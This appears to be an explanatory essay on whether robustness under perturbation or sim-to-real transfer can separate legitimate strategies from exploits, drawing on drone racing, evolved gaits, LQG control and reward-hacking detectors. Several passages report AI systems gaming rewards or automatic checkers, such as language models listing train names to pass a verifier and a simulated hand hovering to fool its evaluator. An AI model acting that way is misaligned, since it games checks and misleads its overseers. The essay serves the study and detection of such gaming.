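# Legitimate strategies that fail under perturbation or on real hardware

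## What the invariance test is and what counts as a counterexample

The invariance test is a proposed way to tell whether an AI system has solved a task or only found a flaw in how the task was set up. The tester changes the conditions slightly, or moves the system from a simulator to a real machine, and sees whether the result holds. This test can make a legitimate strategy look like a cheat. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to steer a small quadcopter round a figure-eight course. The network passed 46 gates in twelve seconds in simulation but five to seven on the real drone, although the paper reports no trick or loophole.

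### Policies, simulators and changed conditions

A policy is the rule that maps an agent's observations to its actions. The drone's policy is a small network that takes in twenty numbers, including the drone's speed and tilt and the position of the next gate, and outputs four motor commands. Engineers often train such policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. They mostly do this in a simulator, a program that approximates a physical system, because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break.

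A system's dynamics are the rules by which its state changes from one moment to the next, and they depend on friction, mass, motor response and delay. A simulator never gets these exactly right. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists the usual reasons. Real robot limbs bend and vibrate while simulated ones stay rigid, a battery's voltage drops under load, which reduces motor torque, and real motors lag behind their commands. A strategy's nominal model is the one set of dynamics it was designed or trained for. A strategy is fragile if it works under its nominal model and fails after a small change to that model.

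A tester can change the dynamics in two ways. Transfer means taking a strategy developed in a simulator or on one machine and running it on a different real machine. Perturbation means testing a finished strategy under deliberately changed conditions, such as ten percent more friction. The tester knows exactly what a perturbation changed, but a transfer changes many things at once, and nobody has a full list of them.

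Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated environment and the real one. The performance gap of a policy π is |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J_sim(π) and J_real(π) are the average total rewards that π earns in simulation and in reality. The same reality gap can therefore come with a large performance gap for one policy and a small one for another. Ferede and colleagues flew a network trained on drone models with each parameter varied by up to ten percent, and it passed 46 gates in simulation and 38 or 39 in reality.

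That second network was trained with domain randomization, meaning across many randomly varied versions of the simulator. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides the technique into visual randomization, which varies lighting, textures and backgrounds, and dynamics randomization, which varies masses, joint frictions and contact forces. Only dynamics randomization matters much for racing drones that read their own state from sensors. Randomization protects a policy only against changes in the parameters that somebody thought to vary. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, points out this limit for the version of the technique that widens its own ranges during training. The same change in friction can be used during training, as randomization, to shape the policy, or afterwards, as a perturbation, to test it.

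### What makes something an exploit

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2020), the standard account, defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Here, an exploit is any such behaviour, whether the flaw is in the reward or in the simulator.

Their leading example is a robot arm that had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The task comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) and requires reaching, grasping and precise alignment, each of which is hard to learn. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the designers wanted a red brick on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent turned the red brick upside down, which raised its bottom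 face and earned the reward without stacking the bricks.

Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move also surprised human experts and proved pivotal. Learning systems found both the flip and the move, which their designers had not foreseen. On this account, the two differ in whether the specification was right. Winning at Go was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted, while a high bottom face was a poor proxy for a stack. They place such solutions on a spectrum but admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." Much of the later argument depends on this admission.

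Legitimacy is hard to judge because it depends on what the designers wanted, and the same behaviour can be legitimate for one purpose and not for another. Krakovna and colleagues say that if an Atari game is used to test how well a learning algorithm maximises a score, finding a loophole that yields the score is a good sign. If the purpose is to get bricks stacked, exploiting a loophole is a failure. There is also no complete written statement of the purpose to check behaviour against, because agents mostly violate assumptions that never occurred to the designer.

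Their account uses "specification" broadly enough to include the training environment, so a simulator with wrong physics counts as a misspecified task. Their example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk and instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A critic could try to include the drone, because its policy also depended on an error in its simulator's physics, but the definition also requires that the intended outcome is not achieved. The simulated drone did fly through the gates, whereas the sliding robot did not walk even in its own simulator.

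### The appeal of a test that ignores intent

People understandably want a test that doesn't depend on what anyone intended, because the alternative is laborious. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) says that the difficulty of measuring reward hacking (the more common term for exploits of a reward) holds back research on it. The paper plants known loopholes in an environment so that a program can check whether an agent used one, but this works only for the planted loopholes.

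*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for programming agents, looks for the unplanted kind with three automatic detectors: tests hidden from the agent, a check for edits to the test files, and language models that judge whether a solution is a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. A program that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one counts only as a potential hack, and a human reviewer decides. This caution seems right, since a legitimate program that misses one edge case would be flagged too.

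An invariance test would use a second run instead of a reviewer. In the cleanest example, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Some trains go east and others go west, each has cars of various colours, and the model must state a rule that explains the directions. A proper answer would be "a train goes east if it carries a red car." A shortcut is to list the eastbound trains one by one ("train0 goes east, train3 goes east"). A checker that tests only whether the right trains are classified as eastbound accepts both answers.

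Helff and colleagues therefore checked each answer again on the same puzzle, with the trains and cars renamed and the colours unchanged. The rule about red cars still holds, but the list fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut, and the method needs no access to the model's internals or its reasoning. The models that had not gone through reinforcement learning against automatic checkers produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini, which had, produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Some shortcuts looked like general rules but only named particular cars. The renamed check caught these, though a hurried human reader might have missed them.

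This result is impressive, but it owes a great deal to logic. Any rule that mentions only colours and other attributes provably remains true when the trains get new names, so an answer that fails after the renaming must have relied on the names. There is no such guarantee when the physics changes. A driver's braking point may be right on a dry road but too late on a wet one, even though the goal is still to stop at the line. Formally, the best policy is the one with the highest J under particular dynamics. Under different dynamics another policy may be best, and the definition doesn't guarantee that the old one will still be any good. A failure after a change of friction thus has at least two explanations, since the policy may have depended on a flaw or may have been a correct solution to a slightly different problem. Proposals that apply the idea to simulated physical agents, such as the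 Evaluator Stress Test in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), have the same ambiguity.

### Four possible results

Crossing the two kinds of strategy with the two results of a test gives four cells.

| | Survives the change | Fails after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Legitimate strategy** | The drone network that trained with ten percent variation | The drone network that trained on one exact model |
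| **Exploit** | The flipped Lego brick; a boat that circles for points | The robot that slides on hooked legs; creatures that twitch |

The invariance test gives the correct answer in the top left and bottom right. The cases that make people believe in the test, such as the sliding robot, are in the bottom right. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes another, in which creatures evolved in a simulator whose arithmetic accumulated errors when things moved fast. Some of them evolved to twitch small body parts quickly to exploit these errors. The benefit should disappear on real ground or with a better integration method.

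The bottom left of the table holds exploits that the test misses. Krakovna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the agent earned points for hitting green blocks along the track, and learned to circle through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Circling would presumably still score well if the boat were somewhat heavier, because the flaw is in how points are awarded. They also describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator thought it had succeeded. A real camera can be fooled in the same way. Popov and colleagues had matched their simulated arm closely to a real one in their laboratory, and a real arm can turn a brick over, so the Lego flip would presumably work on hardware too. Nobody in these accounts ran the perturbation, so the placements in the table, except those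 of the two drone networks, are inferences from where each flaw lies.

The dispute is about the top right cell, which holds legitimate strategies that fail the test. These are false alarms, because the test labels them exploits. Exploits that pass show that passing is weak evidence that a strategy is legitimate, and the test's defenders can grant this without much loss. False alarms challenge the proposal's other claim, that failing the test is a reason to reject a strategy. They also lead a team that trusts the test to discard solutions it wanted.

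### Conditions for a genuine counterexample

It is easy to put a strategy in the top right cell by assertion. Three conditions keep the exercise honest.

1. The designers endorse the strategy on grounds independent of the test.
2. The strategy achieved the intended outcome under the original conditions.
3. It fails after a change that leaves the goal the same.

A strategy must be judged legitimate on grounds independent of whether it survives the test. If survival is what shows legitimacy, no legitimate strategy can fail, and counterexamples are ruled out by definition. The judgment must also rest on an understanding of how the strategy works. The evaluator who watched the hovering hand approved of what they saw, and that kind of approval doesn't count here.

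A counterexample must have succeeded under the original conditions, which excludes the Lego flip because it never produced a stack. The drone is less clear. A simulated drone passed simulated gates, and whether that was "the intended outcome" depends on whether the designers wanted a good simulated flight or a good real one. Someone who wanted only a good real flight can say that the network never did the job. The more convincing counterexamples will therefore be strategies that first worked on a physical machine, or in a setting where the simulation is the whole task, and later broke.

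The perturbation must leave the goal unchanged, so Helff and colleagues renamed only trains and cars. Had they swapped red for blue among the cars but left the directions alone, a correct rule would have failed, and the failure would have been uninformative. In a physical task, the equivalent of renaming is to change the friction and keep the reward the same. The goal must also remain achievable. A drone whose motors can't lift its weight will fail under any policy, so its failure isn't evidence about the policy it is running. The ordinary move from simulator to racetrack meets this condition, since the network trained with variation flew the same real course.

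### Three readings of a failure

People who agree on all the facts about the drone can still disagree about what its failure shows. One view is that failure reveals an exploit. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) observes that an optimisation algorithm has no reason to avoid a badly modelled phenomenon that raises its score, so a result that vanishes outside the model probably depended on the model's errors. An opposing view is that good strategies are often fragile, because high performance tends to leave little room for drift. Mouret and colleagues also expect the best solutions on a real robot to be highly tuned, which supports this view. A third view is that robustness is part of the task, so a strategy that works only under its nominal model is legitimate but unfinished. This is consistent with Aljalbout and colleagues, who treat a small performance gap as the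 aim of transfer.

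## The case that failure reveals an exploit

When an algorithm tries thousands of gaits in a simulator and keeps the one that scores best, there is good reason to distrust the winner. In the notation used earlier, a gait's score is J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π), where J_real(π) is how well policy π would do on a real robot and e(π) is how far the simulator overestimates it. An algorithm that maximizes only J_sim favors a large positive e as much as a large J_real, so some of the winner's score is probably error. Every extra candidate is another chance to find a gait that the simulator overestimates. If the winner collapses on hardware, the simplest explanation is that the lost part of its score was simulator error.

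This argument depends on how the strategy was found. Mouret and colleagues observe that most engineers know roughly where their simulation tools go wrong and avoid relying on those parts. An optimisation algorithm doesn't know where those parts are, so it may rely on them. A braking point that a driver chose and one that a search in simulation found could be equally sensitive to a wet road, but only the second raises the added suspicion that it relies on a simulator error.

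### Simulated gaits on a real robot

Mouret and colleagues measured the effect on a small four-legged robot with two motors in each leg. Every motor swings in a sine wave, and two numbers between 0 and 1 control all eight motors. One sets the posture around which the legs swing, and the other sets how widely they swing. An evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the better candidates of each generation and varies them to make the next, chose the two numbers in simulation to maximize the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best simulated gaits covered 1,294 mm on average, but the same gaits averaged 411 mm on the real robot.

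The real results also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 425 mm against 55 mm in simulation. A spread that wide around a mean of 411 mm is possible only if at least one gait covered about 800 mm. The same search in the same simulator therefore produced some gaits that worked fairly well on the real robot and others that didn't, so the simulator's faults can't have affected them all equally.

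Mouret and colleagues give two causes of the failures. The simulator modelled foot contact too crudely to reproduce slipping, so any gait that depended on subtle contacts behaved differently on a real floor. Gaits that keep the robot off balance are also harder to simulate, because an unstable system amplifies small errors. Only the first clearly favours the view that failure reveals an exploit, because an unstable gait can fail after a small modelling error even if it took no advantage of that error.

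Their best evidence for the exploit view is a pair of maps showing the score for every combination of the gait's two parameters, one from 5,500 trials in simulation and the other from 5,500 on the real robot. The simulated map has four main peaks. The real one is noisier and seems to have a single important peak, and the high-scoring regions of the two maps overlap only in a small zone. A search that ends in the top left corner of the simulated map finds a gait with an excellent simulated score and a very bad real one. The difference between the two scores is the error term e(π). The overlap also contains many gaits that cover more than 900 mm in both maps, about as far as hand-tuned gaits, so the search could have found a gait that worked in both.

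They then changed the search to look for gaits that do well on both simulated distance and a transferability function, which scores how closely the simulator matches reality for each gait. Measuring this for every gait would take thousands of real trials, so the method estimates it from about ten. The search runs for 200 generations with 40 gaits in each. Every 20 generations, the real robot runs the gait that differs most from the others, and the experimenters record how far its path departs from the simulated one. A regression model then predicts the mismatch for untested gaits from three features of the simulated run: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading. At the end, the experimenters choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted transferability is above a limit they have set.

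The gaits chosen this way covered similar distances in simulation and in reality. They went further on the real robot than the gaits from every rival method, including one that searched for a gait in 20 trials on the robot itself and one that adjusted a simulated gait in ten small steps on the hardware.

This success supports the diagnosis that unconstrained search drifts into regions where the simulator is wrong. It doesn't quite justify calling every gait the method rejects an exploit. The transferability score measures the distance between two paths, so a gait that went further on the real floor than in simulation would also score badly. The best possible gait in simulation and the best possible gait in reality each covered about 1,500 mm, and the method found neither. Mouret and colleagues present the method as a way to find good gaits where the simulator can be trusted, and a low transferability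 score means only that a gait lies outside that region.

### Making the wrong things unreliable

An older method removes the incentive to exploit the simulator while the search is still running. Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, starts from the fact that every simulator leaves out most of the world and models the rest inaccurately. He calls the real interactions that the designer chooses to model the "base set". He calls everything else that the simulator needs to run, but that corresponds to nothing real, "implementation aspects".

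One of his examples is a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A programmer has to make the simulated sensor return something, and might always use 7. The range is a fact about the world, but the 7 is an artefact of the program, so a controller that relies on it will probably fail on the real robot.

Jakobi's remedy is to vary every implementation aspect at random from one trial to the next and to score each controller on its average over several trials. A controller that depends on an artefact then does well in some trials and badly in others, so selection favours controllers that ignore it. The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and his co-workers added a constant level of extra noise within every trial, and some controllers evolved to use it. Those controllers were reliable in simulation but failed badly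 on the real robot.

Jakobi tested the method on a Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, in a T-shaped maze. A lamp shone from one side as the robot drove down the first corridor, and at the junction the robot had to turn towards that side. The robot's infrared sensors reach only about 8 cm, so almost everywhere in the maze they respond as they would in an endless straight corridor. Jakobi therefore left the junction out of his simulation, which moved the robot down one corridor and then placed it, turned ninety degrees, in the middle of a second one.

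This left a solid wall behind the robot where the real maze has an opening. Jakobi treated that stretch of wall as an implementation aspect, so the sensors facing it returned their maximum in some trials, low values in others and random values in others. He also varied the width of the corridors, the starting angle and the length of the lit section. The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Jakobi reports that the controllers that did reliably well in it were extremely robust on the real robot. He reports the same for controllers from a second experiment, in which a robot used a camera to tell a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle.

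This gives the exploit view a more careful argument than the first one. If a controller fails when an implementation aspect changes, it must have depended on that aspect, and since nothing real corresponds to the aspect, the dependence was a mistake. This argument doesn't require guessing what the designer wanted. Most of the work is in separating the simulator's implementation aspects from those that correspond to something real, which Jakobi calls the hardest part because many artefacts are subtle by-products of the modelling.

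Jakobi requires a controller to be both base set exclusive, meaning that it relies only on the base set, and base set robust, meaning that it tolerates small errors in how the simulator models the base set. He secures robustness separately, by varying the base set features slightly from trial to trial, which can make a good strategy slower. A controller that lacks either property can fail on the real robot, so failure there does not by itself reveal an exploit. A controller that is not base set exclusive has used an artefact, but one that lacks only robustness may rely entirely on real features, such as how the wheels respond to the motors, and fail because their real values differ too much from the simulated ones.

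Jakobi did not need to tell these two failures apart, because he wanted controllers that worked and either fault would stop them, but someone who uses failure to label a strategy does. Jakobi expects controllers that correct themselves through feedback to tolerate more error than those that act once without correction. He notes, however, that even a strategy with no correction can succeed if the target is large enough, and compares this to hitting a barn door with a shotgun from five paces. Whether a strategy without feedback survives the move to hardware can therefore depend on the size of the target, which is not evidence of whether the strategy cheated.

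### A general rule and its evidence

*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* makes the strongest version of the claim, that if an agent's high reward disappears when physics parameters change slightly, the agent "was exploiting a simulation bug." By the same reasoning, if a language model's high grade from an automatic judge disappears when the layout of its answer changes, the model was exploiting the judge's preference for that layout.

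The method, the Evaluator Stress Test, turns this into a number. Let J(y) be the judge's score for an answer y and H(y) its true value, which for text means how good people find it. The researchers make five versions of the answer that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that paraphrase the content and keep the format. The format sensitivity Δ_fmt is the average drop in J across the first five, and the content sensitivity Δ_cnt is the average drop across the second five. The statistic is

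G(y) = Δ_fmt / (Δ_fmt + Δ_cnt + ε),

where ε is a small constant that guards against division by zero. G is supposed to lie between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.6 marks the answer as gaming the judge. The researchers chose this threshold by tuning against human labels. They illustrate the method with two summaries that the judge graded almost equally. The last column below applies the formula to their figures, leaving out ε.

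| Summary | Judge's grade | Human grade | Δ_fmt | Δ_cnt | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and concise | 8.1 | 7.9 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Repetitive, full of bullet points and headings | 8.2 | 5.1 | 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 |

Both verdicts agree with the human grades, but 1.63 is outside the stated range because the content sensitivity is negative, meaning that the judge scored the paraphrases higher than the original. Had the content sensitivity been −0.40, G would have been 0.31 / (−0.09), or about −3.4. That is far below 0.6, so a more lopsided case would have passed as legitimate. The definition has no rule for negative values, and adding one would fix this.

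The theorem that accompanies the statistic has the same problem. If G exceeds a threshold τ, the theorem guarantees that the average gap between J and H is at least τ/(1 − τ) × Δ_cnt, minus an allowance for imperfect rewriting. With τ = 0.6, the first term is 1.5 × Δ_cnt, or −0.18 for the repetitive summary. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the gap is at least some negative number, which is also true of an honest answer. The judge and the human graders actually differed by 3.1 points out of ten.

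These are flaws in the formula, and the idea behind it could still be sound. The perturbations do help on text. The researchers combined them with two other detectors and tested the combination on 1,200 responses that people had labelled. Removing the perturbations lowered the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, from 0.734 to 0.694. But the stress test alone caught only 12 to 18 percent of the cases they built to test gaming that doesn't depend on layout, such as confident falsehoods and invented citations. This fits the earlier point that some exploits survive a change of conditions.

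The evidence on simulated agents does not support the claim well, because the detectors did not change the physics and watch for collapsing rewards. The method was tested on 2,156 episodes that experts had labelled, from 15 environments that included Atari games and simulated walking robots. Of the episodes it flagged, the experts had also judged 78.4 percent to be reward hacking (its precision), and it found 81.7 percent of the experts' cases (its recall).

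The appendix suggests that they did nothing of the kind. It describes six detectors:

- a comparison of the reward with a separate measure of true performance
- a search for odd statistical patterns in the rewards
- a check on whether reward and true performance stop rising and falling together
- a search for unusual sequences of actions
- a flag for scores far outside the normal range
- a monitor for tampering with the code that computes the reward

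None of the six detectors reruns a policy with different friction, mass or timing. The table of results with components removed one at a time lists only these six, and no perturbation. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, had already reported the same precision and recall for the same six detectors on the same number of labelled episodes. The figures are probably useful evidence about those detectors, but they don't show that a reward which vanishes under slightly different physics came from a bug.

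The researchers' review of errors also shows that automatic checks can mistake an unfamiliar solution for a cheat. They examined 50 false positives, and in 42 percent of them the detectors had flagged a new but legitimate strategy. In one case, HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, began to move backwards early in training. The detector for unusual actions flagged this, but the exploration eventually led to a 12 percent gain in energy efficiency. Nobody had changed the physics, so this isn't an example of a legitimate strategy failing the invariance test.

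### Where the inference is sound

In the train puzzles described earlier, failing the renaming check does reveal an exploit. Helff and colleagues call this check Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. A rule that avoids names can't fail it, because the renaming is one-to-one and every fact the rule uses has an exact counterpart in the renamed puzzle. There is no such proof for hidden tests of computer programs.

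The results suggest that the check detects a systematic behavior. Helff and colleagues used 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, produced 368 shortcuts. Half of them came from the 250 hardest puzzles, where it found a valid rule only 3 percent of the time. The full GPT-5 produced four shortcuts. Across all the models, 40 shortcuts came from the easier half of the difficulty levels and 458 from the harder half. The models seem to have listed trains by name mainly when they could not find a rule.

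Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, so they can't determine what causes the shortcuts by comparing those models. They tested the cause more directly by training two copies of the same seven-billion-parameter open model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. A checker that looked only at the original names rewarded one copy, and a checker that used renamed puzzles rewarded the other. For the first copy, the reward under the original names and the reward under new names rose together until about step 250, then separated, and ended about 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The flawed checker was enough to produce the shortcuts, and the one that used renamed puzzles prevented them, at least in one small model and one kind of puzzle.

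Results like these make the general claim attractive, and the open question is how much of this carries over to friction.

### What the change must leave alone

*Detecting Proxy Gaming* states the necessary premise openly, as its Assumption 1. For any valid perturbation T, the true value of the perturbed result must stay close to the true value of the original:

|H(y) − H(T(y))| ≤ δ, with probability at least 1 − α,

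where δ is the permitted error and α the chance of exceeding it. The inference from failure to exploit depends on this. If the score J falls sharply and the true value H stays where it was, the lost part of the score can't have reflected true value. If H falls along with J, the drop shows only that the result became worse and the score recorded it.

In the text experiments, the researchers could check whether each rewrite preserved the original's meaning. They required it to stay close in meaning by two automatic measures, and human raters judged 87 percent of a sample to be equivalent. When a change of format failed these checks, the share of honest answers that the test wrongly flagged rose from 6.2 to 18.3 percent. Even on text, then, the test is less reliable when the perturbation doesn't preserve meaning.

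Renaming trains satisfies the premise exactly, with δ equal to zero, and some changes to a physics simulator come close. For example, a simulator computes motion in small time steps, which a tester can make smaller. The step size is part of the calculation, not the physical world, so in Jakobi's terms it is an implementation aspect. A gait that works only with coarse steps relies on errors in the calculation, as did the evolved creatures that gained speed by twitching.

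Friction is different because it is part of the environment. For physical agents, the researchers replace the checks on meaning with "physics constraint bounds." These bounds can keep an altered world plausible, but they can't establish that a given policy should do equally well in it. H can fall while the goal stays the same, as with the braking point on a wet road. On a slicker floor, the four-legged robot may actually cover less ground, which would lower its score even if its gait had never exploited a flaw in the simulator.

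## The case that good strategies are often fragile: controllers near a limit

A gait may simply cover less ground on a slick floor, but other good strategies stop working altogether after a change of one or two percent. Control theory explains why. It is the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system by measuring it and acting on the measurements. Control engineers write their models as equations, so they can sometimes prove that a controller is the best possible one for a given model, then calculate how wrong the model can be before the controller fails. Some optimal controllers fail when the model is off by about one percent, even though they don't exploit any error in it.

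### The fastest way to move one metre

An object at rest has to move one metre and stop there as quickly as possible. Its motor can speed it up or slow it down by at most 1 m/s². The fastest plan is to accelerate fully for one second and then brake fully for one second. The object covers half a metre in the first second, reaches 1 m/s, and covers the other half metre while braking.

No plan is faster. After t seconds the object can't be moving faster than t metres per second. If it has to be at rest at time T, it also can't be moving faster than T − t metres per second, or it would be unable to stop in time. The distance it covers is therefore at most the area under the lower of these two speed limits, plotted against time, which is T²/4. Covering one metre therefore takes at least 2 s, and only full acceleration followed by full braking does it in that time. Any driver would understand this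 plan, and it doesn't rely on a quirk of a simulator.

If the switch from accelerating to braking comes 20 milliseconds late, the object is moving at 1.02 m/s and has gone 52 cm when braking begins. It brakes as hard as it can, but at t = 2 s it is 4 cm past the mark and still moving at 4 cm/s. The motor is already at its limit, so no controller could prevent the overshoot once the switch is late. If the object stops, reverses and returns as fast as it can, it comes to rest on the mark at about t = 2.44 s.

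A plan that uses only 80 percent of the available force takes 2.24 s, 12 percent longer than at full force. If the controller also switches to braking 20 ms late, it can brake at 0.86 m/s² instead of the planned 0.8 and still stop on the mark. The table shows how much delay each plan can tolerate if the controller measures its position and speed and brakes harder when it has to.

| Share of the force in the plan | Planned time | Longest delay it can absorb |
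|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 s | none |
| 95% | 2.05 s | 13 ms |
| 90% | 2.11 s | 27 ms |
| 80% | 2.24 s | 60 ms |

Holding force in reserve makes a plan slower, so the slower plans have a margin and the fastest one doesn't. A racing driver who corners at the limit of the tyres' grip makes the same trade-off. Someone who applied the invariance test with a delay of 20 ms would label the best plan an exploit and accept the one that is 12 percent slower.

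Optimising doesn't always use up the margin in this way. Driving a car two percent faster or slower than its most economical speed uses almost no extra fuel, because the consumption curve is flat at its lowest point. The one-metre move is fragile because the best plan lies against a hard limit and the goal has no tolerance on the far side. The other common source of fragility is an unstable system that the controller must keep correcting, where even a flat minimum gives little protection.

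### Doyle's example

The standard example comes from LQG control, a method engineers developed from the late 1950s onwards. Given a model with linear dynamics, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise (hence the name), it yields the controller with the lowest possible average cost. In their lecture slides *Control System Design*, Bernhardsson and Åström write that LQG became popular because it automates the design, shows engineers the best achievable performance, and suited the space programme and aircraft designers, who often had good models.

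A controller's gain margin is how far the strength of its action can drift before the system becomes unstable. The full abstract of *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) is "There are none," meaning that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margin.

His counterexample has two states, x₁ and x₂, which the controller should keep near zero:

- x₁′ = x₁ + x₂ + w
- x₂′ = x₂ + u + w
- y = x₁ + v

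The dash marks a rate of change, u is the controller's push, w is a random disturbance, and y is the only measurement, which contains noise v. Without a push, both states grow faster and faster, like the tilt of a broom that no one is balancing. The aim is to minimize the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets how much deviations matter compared with effort. The number σ sets how strong the disturbance is compared with the measurement noise.

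The optimal controller has two parts. An estimator runs the model forward to get estimates x̂₁ and x̂₂, and corrects both by d times the difference between the measurement and x̂₁. The control law then applies the input u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂). Doyle's formulas for the two gains are f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Setting q and σ to 60 makes both gains 10.

Suppose the real motor is slightly stronger or weaker than the modelled one, so that the system receives m·u instead of u, while the estimator still uses m = 1. The complete system has four variables, the two states and their two estimates, and its motion is a combination of four modes. It is stable only if all four modes die away. The rates at which the modes grow or shrink are the roots of a polynomial of degree four. If every mode dies away, that polynomial is a product of factors with only positive coefficients, so its coefficients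 must all be positive too.

Doyle found that only the last two coefficients depend on m. Stability therefore requires

1 + (1 − m)df > 0 and d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0.

With f = d = 10, the first condition becomes 1 + 100(1 − m) > 0, so m must be below 1.01. The second becomes 16 + 200(m − 1) > 0, so m must be above 0.92. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability criterion raises the lower limit to about 0.93. The system is unstable if the motor is slightly more than one percent stronger than its model, or eight percent weaker.

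No choice of q and σ gives this system a comfortable margin. Both gains are always greater than 4, so the upper limit, 1 + 1/(df), is always less than 1.0625. When the weights are large enough that f = d = 100, the upper limit is 1.0001 and the lower one is at least 0.99. Engineers raise q to correct deviations more firmly, and raise σ to make the estimator follow the measurements more closely. Doyle remarks that they had often treated both as informal ways of making a design less sensitive, but here both shrink the margin.

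The fragility comes from having to act on estimates of the states. If sensors measured both states perfectly, the controller would need no estimator and the push would be u = −f(x₁ + x₂). The polynomial would then be s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, and the system would be stable for every m above 2/f. With f = 10, the motor could have any strength above a fifth of its modelled value. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, controllers of this simpler kind are guaranteed to be stable for any gain from half the modelled value upwards, under a mild condition on the cost. The guarantee disappears when the controller acts on estimates, because the estimator predicts the effect of each push with the wrong m and the controller then responds to the wrong estimate.

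The controller is still at a flat minimum of the cost. Multiplying its output by a factor very close to one would hardly change the cost, but by the time the factor reaches 1.01, the cost is infinite.

### A defect in the method

Doyle and other control engineers saw this result as a fault in LQG rather than a defence of fragile controllers, and he concluded that designers had to test the margins of each design. The example can therefore be read as support for the invariance test, since a two percent perturbation would have exposed a controller that nobody should install.

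Doyle's controller is a legitimate strategy, even though nobody should install it. It holds both states near zero, as intended, and minimises the cost function for the modelled system. It does not exploit any error in the mathematics.

A more accurate model would also affect the two kinds of failure differently. The twitching creatures relied on errors in their simulator, so a more accurate one would have taken away their advantage. Doyle's controller fails when its model of the motor is wrong, and a more accurate model would make it work.

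A stronger objection is that the specification was flawed, because the cost function contained no term for uncertainty about the motor. The optimisation therefore produced a controller that tolerated little error in the motor, much as the Lego agent flipped the brick without stacking it. The cases are similar, but a flipped brick is not a stack under any physics, whereas Doyle's controller works in the situation its designer described. Anyone who thinks tolerance of small errors was always part of the intended outcome will find this answer too lenient.

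The repair supports the idea that performance and margin compete. Doyle suggested making the estimator less than optimal by designing it for fictitious noise. This grew into a method called loop transfer recovery, which a UC Berkeley (2016) lecture credits to him. The designer assumes that very large disturbances enter at the same point as the controller's push. The estimator then relies less on its own prediction of the push's effect, and the margins move towards those of the controller that measures everything. However, the estimate is worse under the actual noise.

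Doyle's argument has two limits. First, he could calculate why his controller fails because his system was linear and fully specified. Nobody can do that calculation by hand for a neural network that flies a drone, so his example doesn't show that any particular failure of such a network comes from a legitimate strategy. Second, he built the example to prove that the best controller for a model can be fragile, so it doesn't show how often good controllers are fragile.

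### Five controllers for one pendulum

A benchmark that scores performance and robustness separately gives better evidence of how often good strategies are fragile. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) maintains a double pendulum, a two-link robot arm that hangs from a shoulder joint. It is called an acrobot if only the elbow motor can drive it, and a pendubot if only the shoulder motor can. The controller has to swing the arm up from hanging and balance it upright. One motor can't lift the arm directly, so the arm has to build up energy by swinging.

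The performance score for the simulated acrobot starts at 1 and loses points for time, energy, torque, jerky commands and high speeds. The robustness score is the share of swing-ups that still succeed when DFKI disturbs the simulation in five ways, with 21 settings of each. DFKI's *Controller Robustness* lists the disturbances as errors in the model's parameters, noise in the measured velocity, noise in the torque, motors that over- or undershoot their commands, and time delay. To test the first, DFKI changes a parameter in the simulator but leaves the old value in the controller, which is the purest form of the invariance test.

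Five controllers appear in both DFKI's *Acrobot Simulation Performance Leaderboard* and its accompanying robustness table. Four of them use iterative LQR, which is related to Doyle's method and plans a swing-up by repeatedly approximating the arm's dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic.

| Controller | Swing-up time | Performance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned swing-up, gains from the planner | 4.15 s | 0.831 | 0.298 |
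| Planned swing-up, followed by replanning | 4.15 s | 0.806 | 0.685 |
| Planned swing-up, followed by time-varying LQR | 3.98 s | 0.800 | 0.861 |
| Constant replanning with no fixed plan | 1.47 s | 0.796 | 0.089 |
| Energy-based control | 4.12 s | 0.728 | 0.503 |

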